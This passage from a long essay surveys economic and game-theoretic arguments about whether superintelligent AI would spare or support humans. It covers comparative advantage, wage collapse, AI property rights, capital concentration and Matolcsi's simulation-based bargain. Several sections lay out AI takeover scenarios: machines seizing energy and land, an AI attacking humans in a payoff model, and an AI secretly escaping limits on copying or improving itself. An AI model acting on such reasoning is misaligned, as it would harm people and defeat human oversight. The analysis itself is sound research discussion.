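Smith is aware of the horse example, but he argues that people could keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. His main candidate is computing power, which AI needs for every task and human brains and muscles don't use.

In his example, an AI doctor can use one unit of computing power to provide an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the AI could use the same unit to do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. It makes sense to leave the appointment to the human, even though the AI would be five times better at it, because society would otherwise lose $2,000 of engineering to gain an appointment worth $800 more.

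Smith argues that no amount of cheap computing power would undo this. A society with more AI would be richer and have more to spend on the things AI does best, so using AI for anything else would become even more wasteful. But someone who can build another unit of computing power doesn't have to take one away from engineering. If a new unit cost $50, an AI doctor would provide $950 of value after that cost, while a human doctor who worked for nothing would provide $200. The human could compete only if the new unit cost more than $800.

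So the argument depends on computing power staying expensive. Smith has some evidence that it might. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices haven't changed much, so something other than energy must be making factories expensive. This argument is reasonable for human industry over the next few decades, but much weaker for a superintelligence, which would be better than us at designing factories. If it had plenty of energy and too few chips, it would keep building chips until energy, land or materials ran short instead.

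A human body uses 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If energy is the scarce resource and a machine can do a person's daily work with 1 kilowatt-hour, the machine would never give the person more than that for the work. The worker would starve despite having a comparative advantage in something.

Smith accepts that if more energy is all it takes to make more computing power, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He points out that markets have done similar things before. Agribusiness takes most of the water from the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s.

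When Smith republished the essay two years later, he emphasised this danger more. He wrote that the real economic threat from AI is that it will take the land and energy we need, not that it will take all our jobs. He recommended laws to limit how much of each data centres can use. In the original essay, he had said that most governments would probably step in before people starved.

That may be a good policy for an economy in which people own the AI and governments can restrain the owners. Smith explicitly assumes that people own it, and lists AI demanding ownership of its own means of production as a separate worry, which is the one that matters for an indifferent superintelligence. A government strong enough to keep such a machine away from our energy could protect us whether or not our work was worth anything.

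### Wages nobody could live on

Even if there is always some work for people, we can't infer from comparative advantage what it will pay. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues, in response to a more optimistic writer, that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks and earn a fraction of what they earn now. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, also argues that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI becomes very capable.

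A simple model shows what competition for land could do to wages. Suppose that output depends on land T and labour L, where L counts human workers and equally good machine workers together:

Y = T^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is ⅔ × (T/L)^(1/3). If machines make the workforce a thousand times larger and the amount of land stays the same, total output rises a hundredfold. Wages fall to a tenth of what they were, and the rent on each acre rises a hundredfold. A worker who could once rent ten acres can now rent only a hundredth of an acre.

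Wages needn't fall at all if workers mainly need things that machines can produce, such as tools and factories, and these multiply as fast as the workforce does. Wages could still fall if workers also need something that nobody can make more of. Energy may be plentiful for a long time, but a machine that has already captured the Sun's whole output can't easily get more.

Smith discusses a more detailed model by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the change could be sudden. As long as some tasks still need a person, human work can become more valuable as machines improve. Once machines can do all of these tasks, people become a poor substitute for machines, and wages collapse, though not to zero. Korinek and Suh also find that scarce land and energy could hold wages down in the long run, while innovation could push them up. If the model is right, we could infer very little about our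 safety from rising wages before the collapse.

### Could we trade with ants?

When someone suggests that a superintelligence might trade with us, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) thinks most people who say this are wrong about why we don't. They assume that ants have nothing to offer, or that we could take whatever they have. But ants could clean the inside of pipes, look for leaks behind walls, carry glue into tiny cracks and guard crops from other insects, and we can't get much of this work by force.

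Ants would also be cheap to hire. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. Grace supposes that we would pay the colony $5 a day, to make the job better than foraging. She estimates that it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria each day for this, whereas human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay them. If we could make them understand that we'd leave honey in the garden in exchange for their leaving the house, both sides would gain.

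AI systems can talk to us, so communication won't be an obstacle to trade. Grace is right that the weak can still be useful, and that a machine might have odd jobs for us long after it became powerful. But she also accepts that we will eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. Even ants that could talk would have trouble keeping a nest on a valuable building site. We might pay them to move if that were easier than killing them, but they would still need somewhere to go.

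A better reason for hope is that we might not need to be very useful. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of a machine's resources. If that's right, we only have to be worth that much to it. Shulman objected, in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that Soares had left out our possible value for trade and science. For example, a machine might want to study the civilisation that built it. But it could probably learn what it wanted from records, brain scans and a few thousand people, so it would need another reason to keep the other eight billion alive.

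### Turning a conflict into a market

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, look for a way to make peace between humans and AI systems benefit both sides. They focus mainly on systems of very roughly human ability that have goals we don't want them to have and some chance of defeating us.

Under present law, such a system is its company's property, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. The company has good reason to do this if the system's goals differ from its own. The system has good reason to stop the company, and everyone who might help it. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

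| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leads to a worse result for both.

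Threatening the AI with punishment won't help, because it already expects us to destroy it. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because after a successful attack there might be no courts left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AI a right not to be deleted while still making it work for us. With the numbers above, this could keep the peace if humans gave up 1,500 of their 5,000 to treat the AI better, because the AI would then get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by fighting. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal would work. Giving the AI the 1,000 it needed would leave humans with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

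#### Rights to trade

They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them or damage what they own. Companies already have these rights. An AI could then design a vaccine for someone in return for computing power, and either side could go to court if the other cheated. The deals would be small enough for courts to handle.

In their model, each round of trade gives both sides 3 units. This is tiny compared with 5,000, but an attack ends the game, whereas trade can go on. After 1,667 rounds, each side has 5,001. The payoffs are now:

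| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think that passing a law could help even if it didn't change anyone's payoffs, because it would show AI systems that humans intended to trade.

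They support this with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that commerce can make people less hostile to each other, but it is less relevant to a machine that feels no hostility to begin with and might have a better use for our land.

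#### How patient would the machine have to be?

In the model, a player who attacks gets 5,000 units in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real machine could keep those earnings and attack as well, an important option that the model leaves out. Each round it waited would earn it 3 more units, so waiting would be worthwhile only if a round's delay reduced the value of attacking by less than 3 units, or 0.06%.

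Salib and Goldstein ignore that players may care less about later rewards, and write that including this would generally just mean more rounds were needed. This is true only if the players are very patient. If each round is worth 0.1% less to a player than the one before, then at 3 units a round, all future rounds together are worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 units, so no number of rounds would add up to 5,000.

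Trade also depends on neither side knowing when it will end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose both sides knew that human work would be worthless to the machine in ten years. The machine would have no reason to keep trading after that, so humans would have a reason to attack before then. The machine would expect this and want to attack even earlier. Trade could collapse long before our work lost its value.

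#### A much stronger machine

The most important objection is that a party strong enough to ignore the law has no need to obey it. Salib and Goldstein largely agree. They say an arbitrarily powerful AI could attack us and lose almost nothing, and would have little to gain from trade. If energy were its limiting resource, they add, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

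But they think a machine would have to be extremely powerful before this happened. It would have to win quickly, at almost no risk, and before we could destroy things it wanted. They also note that humans could prepare a system to destroy valuable resources automatically after a takeover. In the inequality about the plot of land, this would raise c, the cost of taking the plot. The threat would make us safer even if we had nothing to sell.

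They give an example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect to end up with 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more than this. Now suppose the machine has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources. The machine can expect about 98%, so it would leave us at most about 2% to avoid a war. We could live very well on 2% of the solar system. But a superintelligence might be much more confident of winning and expect the war to destroy much less, in which case the most it would offer us is close to nothing.

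Salib and Goldstein would try to slow this down by denying AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves, or to have much privacy. They would also make the systems' other rights conditional on not building up the power to harm us. These limits seem sensible while we can still enforce them. But an AI that could secretly escape them would have a strong reason to do so, since more power would let it keep the profits of trade without needing our permission.

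### Living on rent under the machines' law

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that whether machines share our law matters more than whether they share our values. People with very different values live together peacefully because they can own things, trade, and settle disputes in court. Hanson compares humans in a world of far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees don't expect to do much useful work there, so they need a country that will respect their savings. If the machines used the same law with us as they used among themselves, robbing us would weaken the rules that protected them from each other.

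This is a better argument than the one from comparative advantage, because it doesn't require our work to be worth anything. The family on the plot could live on rent. It might still become poor if it sold the plot too cheaply. Salib and Goldstein point out that trade in resources lasts only until the machines have bought the ones they want. A law that let people rent land to machines but not sell it would reduce this danger.

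The argument requires many machines that need protection from each other. If Soares is right that a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, that AI would have no other machines to uphold the law with. And even a large society of machines could protect its own members' property without protecting ours. American settlers had strict laws against stealing each other's land while Congress was breaking up the reservations. Retirees are safer than Native Americans were, partly because they can vote and because most workers expect to retire one day, whereas machines wouldn't expect to become human.

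Salib and Goldstein doubt that AI systems would need the vote to keep their property. They observe that foreign companies can't vote either, yet few governments tax them into ruin, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. If machines made the laws, people with nothing to sell couldn't count on the same protection.

Hanson's hope is most plausible if machines become powerful gradually, under laws we have already written. Thousands of AI systems might then own property under the same rules as we do. A machine that proposed taking land from anyone who used it less productively would alarm every weaker machine, which could lose its own land the same way. To avoid this, the proposal would have to single out humans, and the other machines would have to trust that it would stop there.

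## Rich and poor humans: who would own what machines produce

Hanson's family could live on rent because it owned land. Most people own little and live on what they earn. Suppose that AI companies solve alignment in the narrow sense that machines do what their owners tell them, and that the machines can do every job more cheaply than a person. Anyone without property would then have nothing to sell. The owners' position toward the rest of humanity would be much like a superintelligence's position toward all of us, and we can ask what reason they would have to support everyone else.

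The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started a long argument about this at the end of 2025. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, take their theme from Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war destroys large fortunes. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. (Piketty's own claim was a little milder. In the talk *New thoughts on capital in the twenty-first century*, he predicted a high concentration of wealth but not an infinite one.)

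### When machines can do all the work

A country's income goes partly to workers, as wages, and partly to the owners of *capital*, which means everything productive besides labour, such as tools, factories and computers. In rich countries, capital's share has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel say this is because tools need people to use them. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each hammer brings in less and each worker earns more. If robots can swing the hammers and build more robots, this effect no longer keeps capital's share steady.

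Economists measure how easily firms can switch between machines and workers by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about σ% more machines per worker. In a standard model,

capital income ÷ wages = a × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers and a is a constant. Most studies put σ below 1, which makes the exponent negative, so owners' share shrinks as they accumulate more machines. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI to push σ above 1. Suppose that workers start with two-thirds of all income, and that the amount of capital per worker then rises a hundredfold:

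| σ | Output | Wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high | 99.5% |
| 2 | 16 times as high | 4 times as high | 17% |

With σ at 2, wages quadruple even though workers' share collapses. Another hundredfold increase in capital would leave them with about 2% of income. (The model leaves out land and energy, which could push wages below what people need to live on.)

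In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that workers' share of income would fall to zero. He points out that people invest in a machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, every extra machine must earn 33% a year, no matter how many machines already exist. If the return drops below that, capital stops growing, perhaps when its owners receive 70% or 80% of income.

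If this is right, owners would still need workers, who would keep some bargaining power. But obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than it looks. Last year's chip loses its value largely because the same money now buys a better one, so the amount of work machines can do may keep growing even if the money invested in them doesn't. A shortage of land or energy seems more likely to stop that growth.

People might also keep paying for human singers and athletes, however good the machines get. Trammell takes up this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), with a formula for someone's satisfaction:

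u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Goods made by machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total as goods made by people. But once someone has plenty of everything machines make, more of it adds almost nothing, while a concert ticket still adds something. Nearly all spending could then go to human performers.

Trammell still expects workers' share to fall, because machines would also invent new products for people to want. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies kept inventing drinks. Human performances also take up time that people could spend on something better. The prediction seems plausible for most workers, since a taste for human performers could make a few stars very rich without employing many other people. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are currently less than 0.6% of US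 output.

### Why fortunes would drift apart

If nearly all income goes to owners, it matters a great deal who the owners are. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. About 42% of Americans own no shares. Poorer families with any wealth often have much of it in a house, and a cheap house in Kansas City, for example, would contribute little to an automated economy.

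The gap would then compound. Rich people tend to save more of their income, and they can get better returns because some of the best investments are closed to everyone else. The share of American corporate capital in private companies, which ordinary savers can't easily buy into, has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000.

Suppose two people each start with $100,000. One fortune grows at 10% a year and the other at 2%, after whatever their owners spend. After 50 years, the first is worth

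$100,000 × 1.10⁵⁰ ≈ $11.7 million

and the second is worth

$100,000 × 1.02⁵⁰ ≈ $269,000

The richer person now has about 44 times as much, although the poorer one has more than doubled their money. If their heirs carry on in the same way for another 50 years, the ratio will be about 1,900 to 1.

Today, children from poorer families can get good jobs or start companies, and children from richer families may waste their inheritance. In a fully automated economy, jobs would no longer help anyone catch up, and a family that spent its fortune might never recover. Trammell and Patel expect rich people to respond by putting their money in trusts that their heirs can't easily spend. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import modern equipment for workers who are short of it. Natural resources would help some of these countries, but only around 5% of the world's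 income comes from such resources.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doesn't see why this inequality would be a problem in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. That attitude is reasonable if everyone can buy what they need, but it is less comforting if both people in the example want the same farmland, since one can bid 44 times as much as the other. Mowshowitz acknowledges that wealth can also buy political power.

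### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive global tax on capital. They argue that redistribution would be easier to justify than it is now, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to get them to work hard. They particularly want to tax large inheritances, because people seem to care less about leaving money to their heirs than having it themselves, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving.

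They accept that any tax on capital would slow growth, since growth would depend on how much people invest. It would also be hard to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. If one raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the investor would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take a year at most. A tax on natural resources such as land would avoid this problem, because nobody can move land abroad, but it can't raise more than the resources earn.

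Albrecht has a different objection, which would apply even if every country set the same rate. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If a government takes half of their returns, firms will have to pay 10% to attract investment. At that rate, firms will use fewer machines, each worker will produce less, and wages will fall, while savers still earn 5%. This is a strong argument against heavy capital taxes while most people live on wages. Once wages are negligible, though, people without capital would lose almost nothing from a further fall in wages, and would gain from whatever revenue the tax brought in.

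Mowshowitz reports another proposal, from the economist Tom Holden, to tax what rich people consume but not their investments. This should do less damage to growth. But Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership as well as spending, because ownership brings power. And if the richest people compete over who has the biggest fortune, the tax might not raise much.

Governments are already arguing about milder versions of these taxes. According to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes them, the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson considers a tax on computing power a sensible way to slow automation, and President Trump wants AI firms to give something back to the public.

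Keeping everyone comfortable might take only a small tax. An income of $20,000 a year for 8 billion people would cost $160 trillion, which is more than the whole world produces now at market exchange rates. If the world economy grew by 10% a year for 50 years, the same income would cost only a little over 1% of output. Mowshowitz makes a similar point, but adds that once people have no leverage, any support they get is charity. As the earlier example of Bernard Arnault's $77 shows, being able to afford that support doesn't give someone a reason to pay for it.

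### Why governments and firms have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have had more influence than they realise. We influence governments deliberately when we vote, and companies when we choose what to buy. But both also have to take some care of us because they can't function without us. The paper considers this second kind of influence more important, and easy to overlook because we have never had to live without it.

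A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. One that relies on income tax collects more when its citizens prosper. Every government, even a dictatorship, needs soldiers or guards, who might refuse orders or join a revolt if it treats their families too badly.

AI could remove each of these reasons. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and automated weapons and surveillance could replace soldiers and police officers. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would have much less to fear. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps its army human may worry about a neighbour that has automated its own.

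Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people are still well off but have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get food and other necessities, perhaps because AI businesses have outbid them for land and energy. Government payments could prevent the second outcome for a time, but they would make people more dependent on the government, which would control their incomes and no longer need their taxes.

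The owners' need for customers may not protect us. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why firms might automate even if they knew it would ruin their own market. Suppose a firm can save $30,000 a year by replacing a worker, and the worker's lost spending would cost the ten firms in the market $40,000 in profits. The firm bears only $4,000 of this loss, so it gains $26,000, while the ten firms together are $10,000 worse off. Each firm has the same reason to automate whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to stop wouldn't hold.

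Firms as a group would still have a reason to want the government to step in only while their profits depended on ordinary customers. If machines can build whatever the owners want, they can use their factories to make yachts, rockets and more factories for themselves. Trammell notes in the Forethought essay that, in principle, two people competing to own the most capital could absorb almost the whole economy's output.

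### Evidence from states that live on oil

*Rentier states* get much of their income from oil or other resources and depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive to their citizens when they need them less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also cites them as evidence of this, and proposes that governments start taxing AI use before they lose their incentive to look after people.

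Dependence on natural resources doesn't determine how a government treats its people. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), raw materials made up 66% of Botswana's exports in 2010, 62% of Norway's and 50% of Russia's. Norway and Botswana are both democracies, and in 2024 Botswana's governing party lost an election for the first time since independence and gave up power. Countries where the share was above 99% included East Timor, where power has changed hands through elections several times, and Equatorial Guinea, which has had the same president since a coup in 1979. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a lot.

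(Exports are also an imperfect measure of whether a government needs its people. Norway taxes its workers heavily, and most of them have nothing to do with oil.)

The Gulf monarchies are a better comparison. They give their citizens free health care, schooling and often comfortable government jobs, but little power over the government. Foreigners do most of the work in countries such as Qatar and Kuwait, yet they get far less than citizens. If rulers looked after people only for their labour, we would expect the foreigners to get more. Family ties, national feeling and the fear of revolt evidently matter too. This is encouraging mainly for people who would be citizens of a country that AI makes rich.

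No oil state has been able to do without people altogether. Iran had enormous oil revenues in 1978, but strikes by oil workers cut production sharply and helped to bring down the shah. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army wouldn't have to worry about strikes or mutinies. The rentier states therefore show what happens when a government needs its people somewhat less, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if it didn't need them at all.

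### Would anyone stay in charge?

Tom Davidson, another researcher who works on AI and the concentration of power, thinks Kulveit and colleagues are wrong to infer that if most people lose power, everyone will. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that if AI systems obey people and earn no wages, all the income they produce will go to human owners. Those owners could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Only a few countries and companies would be in the lead, so the people running them should be able to coordinate. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

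This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but people without capital would lose their influence either way. Davidson agrees that economic power would probably become very concentrated.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues more hopefully in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that stories of gradual decline leave out organised resistance. They describe one problem making another worse, but rarely describe people noticing and fighting back, as people usually have when technology threatened them. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that AI could help governments predict and suppress it. Both could be right at different times, since strikes and protests should work much better while the economy still depends on the people who take part in them.

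Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some power even after they stop being useful, because they could still do a lot of damage. Society would have to find new ways to give everyone a real say, they suggest, much as people go to the gym once work no longer keeps them fit. Kulveit replied in a comment that weapons such as engineered viruses mostly threaten humans, and would be less and less of a threat to a state that ran on machines. If ordinary people really could coerce the state by threatening it, the state would also have a reason to lock them up or reduce their numbers. This reply seems right about violence, but it doesn't rule out giving people power in other ways, such as shares they can't sell.

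Even today's shareholders would depend on governments more than they do now. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends would have no income if they lost their shares, so they need a state that keeps enforcing their property rights. All of this also assumes that the machines keep obeying. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that relying on human property law to control a superintelligence is like waving an index card that says "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

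### What very rich people give away

If support for the poor becomes charity, it will depend on how generous the owners are. The duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney gave away almost all of his roughly $8 billion fortune while he was alive, and Warren Buffett has promised more than 99% of his. Buffett and Bill Gates also launched the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give most of their wealth to charity, during their lives or when they die. But critics cited by Fortune (2026) say that most signers haven't followed through yet. Fortune also mentions reports that the investor Peter Thiel encouraged Elon Musk to abandon the pledge, arguing that Gates would give the money to left-wing organisations.

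NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called rich technologists' dismissal of philanthropy as fraudulent or useless "cynical and nihilistic". Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But the company also planned to give them supervoting shares, which carry extra votes, before it sold stock to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that such shares are meant to let founders keep control while owning little of the company.

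So the founders could give away most of their wealth and still control what the company's machines do. There may be good reasons for this, such as protecting safety work from impatient shareholders. But the donations don't give the people who receive them a vote.

One large gift also wouldn't stop wealth from becoming more unequal. With a 10% annual return, someone who gave away 80% of a fortune would be as rich as before in about 17 years. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel point out that this would hardly slow the foundations' growth if returns were many times higher. To support people permanently, donors would have to keep giving, and their heirs would have to agree to continue.

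Amodei doesn't claim that generosity will be enough. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune quotes, he wrote that many near-term measures would only help us manage the transition, and that he hopes we can eventually use AI to restructure markets so they work for everyone.

### How different are rich people from machines?

Rich people have several reasons to spare the poor that an indifferent machine would lack. They have friends and relatives who aren't rich. They can feel ashamed, and most rich people would be horrified to watch millions of people starve. They also have selfish reasons to keep the Earth habitable, since they breathe the same air as everyone else and would gain nothing by boiling the oceans.

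Christiano and Soares disagreed about whether a machine would care about us even a trillionth as much as it cared about its other goals. We can be fairly confident that many human owners would care much more than that. If supporting everyone cost 1% of output, a few generous owners might be able to pay for it on their own.

But belonging to the same species has often failed to protect people. The settlers who took Native Americans' land were human, and so were the officials who governed India during its famines. People tend to feel less sympathy for foreigners and for those they rarely meet, and the owners of AI might rarely meet anyone who wasn't an owner. The owners might also want the poor to live differently, have fewer children or move somewhere less desirable, and the poor would have little power to refuse.

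### Whose orders would the machines follow?

A company could therefore solve the technical problem of alignment without settling what happens to most people. If its owners want to clear a valley for a data centre, an AI that follows their intentions more closely will be better at evicting the people who live there.

Perfect obedience would also remove a protection people have today. Governments and companies act through millions of employees, who sometimes leak documents, stall or refuse orders to shoot. An AI that never disobeyed its owner would do none of these things. A misaligned AI would be worse, but that doesn't mean we should want AI to obey whoever owns it.

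Deciding whom a government's AI should obey is even harder. If it answers to the president personally, the president no longer needs the cooperation of officials and soldiers, and could become a dictator. If it answers to the state as an institution, someone has to decide what the state's interests are when its leaders and citizens disagree. Kulveit and colleagues add that every system could do its job as instructed while society got worse for people. One AI might raise a company's profits, another might lobby for the company, and a third might help the government manage the protests.

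Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. It could explain complicated laws, warn people about what they were losing and help them to organise. This would be very useful while their votes and work still counted. Later on, the AI might argue their case very well to people in power who no longer had to listen.

Another possibility is to build AI systems that refuse to help anyone, even their owners, seize power illegally. This would preserve some of the protection that soldiers now provide when they disobey orders. But the systems would have to be hard for their owners to retrain in secret, and the law would have to be worth obeying, since owners with enough influence could change it. Ordinary people have the best chance of getting such rules, and a share of the ownership, while governments still need their votes, taxes and work.

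## A bargain made through simulations

An indifferent machine that had no use for our work might still spare us if it suspected that someone more powerful was watching and would reward it for doing so. David Matolcsi turned this idea into a detailed proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024).

### The offer

Matolcsi imagines a future in which humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. Some people in this future spend a little of their wealth simulating societies that are about to build their own superintelligence. In each simulation, an unaligned AI takes over while the people outside watch.

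The simulation only has to fool a young AI, which is clever enough to take over a planet but hasn't yet built anything much cleverer than itself. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the watchers could let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars.

To earn its reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does this, the watchers reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or starts testing whether its world is a simulation before it has changed its code, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

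If alignment fails in our world and an AI takes over, it would know that people who succeeded elsewhere may have run such simulations. Its situation would look just like one, so it couldn't tell whether it controls the real Earth or is one of the AIs under observation.

### When sparing us pays

Let p be the probability the AI gives to being in one of these simulations. A paperclip maximiser values every planet equally. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. It does better by sparing Earth if

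10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11

or about 9%. If the offer is N planets, the threshold is 1/(N + 1). Matolcsi would vary the offer according to how well the AI behaved:

| What the AI does | Payment | Probability of simulation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves only some people alive and free, or keeps people only as uploads | 2 planets | 33% |
| Leaves everyone alone | 10 planets | 9.1% |
| Also improves Earth in ways its people don't object to | 20 planets | 4.8% |

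The probability depends on how often humans succeed. Suppose that they succeed in a share q of worlds like ours, that an AI takes over in the rest, and that each successful civilisation runs n simulations. Then

p = qn / (qn + 1 − q)

If q is 1% and n is 1,000, p is about 91%. An AI in this position should think it is probably in a simulation, even though only one world in a hundred goes well.

The survivors must give the AI ten planets for every simulation in which it behaves. The condition p > 1/11 is the same as 10qn > 1 − q. Averaged over all worlds, the left side is the number of planets the survivors hand over, and the right side is the number the real AIs give up. With q at 1%, each successful civilisation has to hand over more than 99 planets, whether in one simulation or spread over a thousand.

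Several commenters therefore argued that the number of simulations is irrelevant. Matolcsi agreed that it wouldn't matter to a machine that maximised planets across all worlds. But he thought the first AI to take over might reason less neatly, and might take the offer more seriously if most AIs in its position really were in simulations.

### Why it must commit early

Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that its world is simulated. Committing to spare Earth is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets on average. If it could first find out whether its world is simulated without losing anything, it would spare Earth only in the simulation, and would expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 planets. Every AI would then investigate, and the ones in the real world would have no reason to spare anyone.

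This is why the watchers don't reward an AI that investigates before it commits. It also mustn't make itself much smarter before then, since a much smarter AI might see through the simulation. Once it has changed its code, it is free to conquer the rest of the universe. As it conquers more, it will come to doubt that anyone would bother to simulate so much. It will probably realise eventually that it is giving up a planet for nothing, but by then it can't go back on its promise.

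To make such a promise, an AI must be able to control its own goals, and those of any successors it builds, for a billion years. Matolcsi acknowledges that the AI would have to solve alignment for itself, but he thinks it would want to do that anyway before building anything smarter. He also doesn't expect the offer to prevent a violent takeover, because losing a few planets for killing people is a small penalty if the killing makes the AI more likely to win a universe.

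### From threats to payments

A version of this idea appeared in 2004, in a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him, in a replica of his base. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate, so Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that he should surrender.

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed deterring a rogue AI in a similar way, and he noted the resemblance in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). On the same blog, he described an AI that scores 1 if it takes over ruthlessly and 0.999 if it takes over but lets people run their own lives. If it is ruthless in a simulation, its simulators shut it off and it scores 0. If p is the probability that it is in a simulation, ruthlessness scores 1 − p on average, so the AI should let people run their own lives if p is more than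 0.001. The threshold is so low because this AI gives up very little by sparing us, unlike one that always wants another planet.

Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but was worth trying given the stakes. The AI might destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation. Its programmers might have built in the assumption that its world was real, or its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation. Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture", and *Message to Any Future AI* addresses a version of it directly to the machines.

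Nelson's proposal threatens the AI, whereas Matolcsi's mostly makes it an offer. An agent that gives in to threats encourages others to make more of them, so a sophisticated AI might ignore threats on principle, as Soares expects it to. Matolcsi replies that his proposal isn't a threat, since even an AI that refuses gets a pleasant retirement on a server and should be glad that someone created it.

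### Trade without contact

Matolcsi regards his proposal as a form of *acausal trade*, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. The idea comes from puzzles about prediction. Suppose someone who is good at predicting your choices shows you two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. The closed box contains $1 million only if the predictor expected you to leave the open one.

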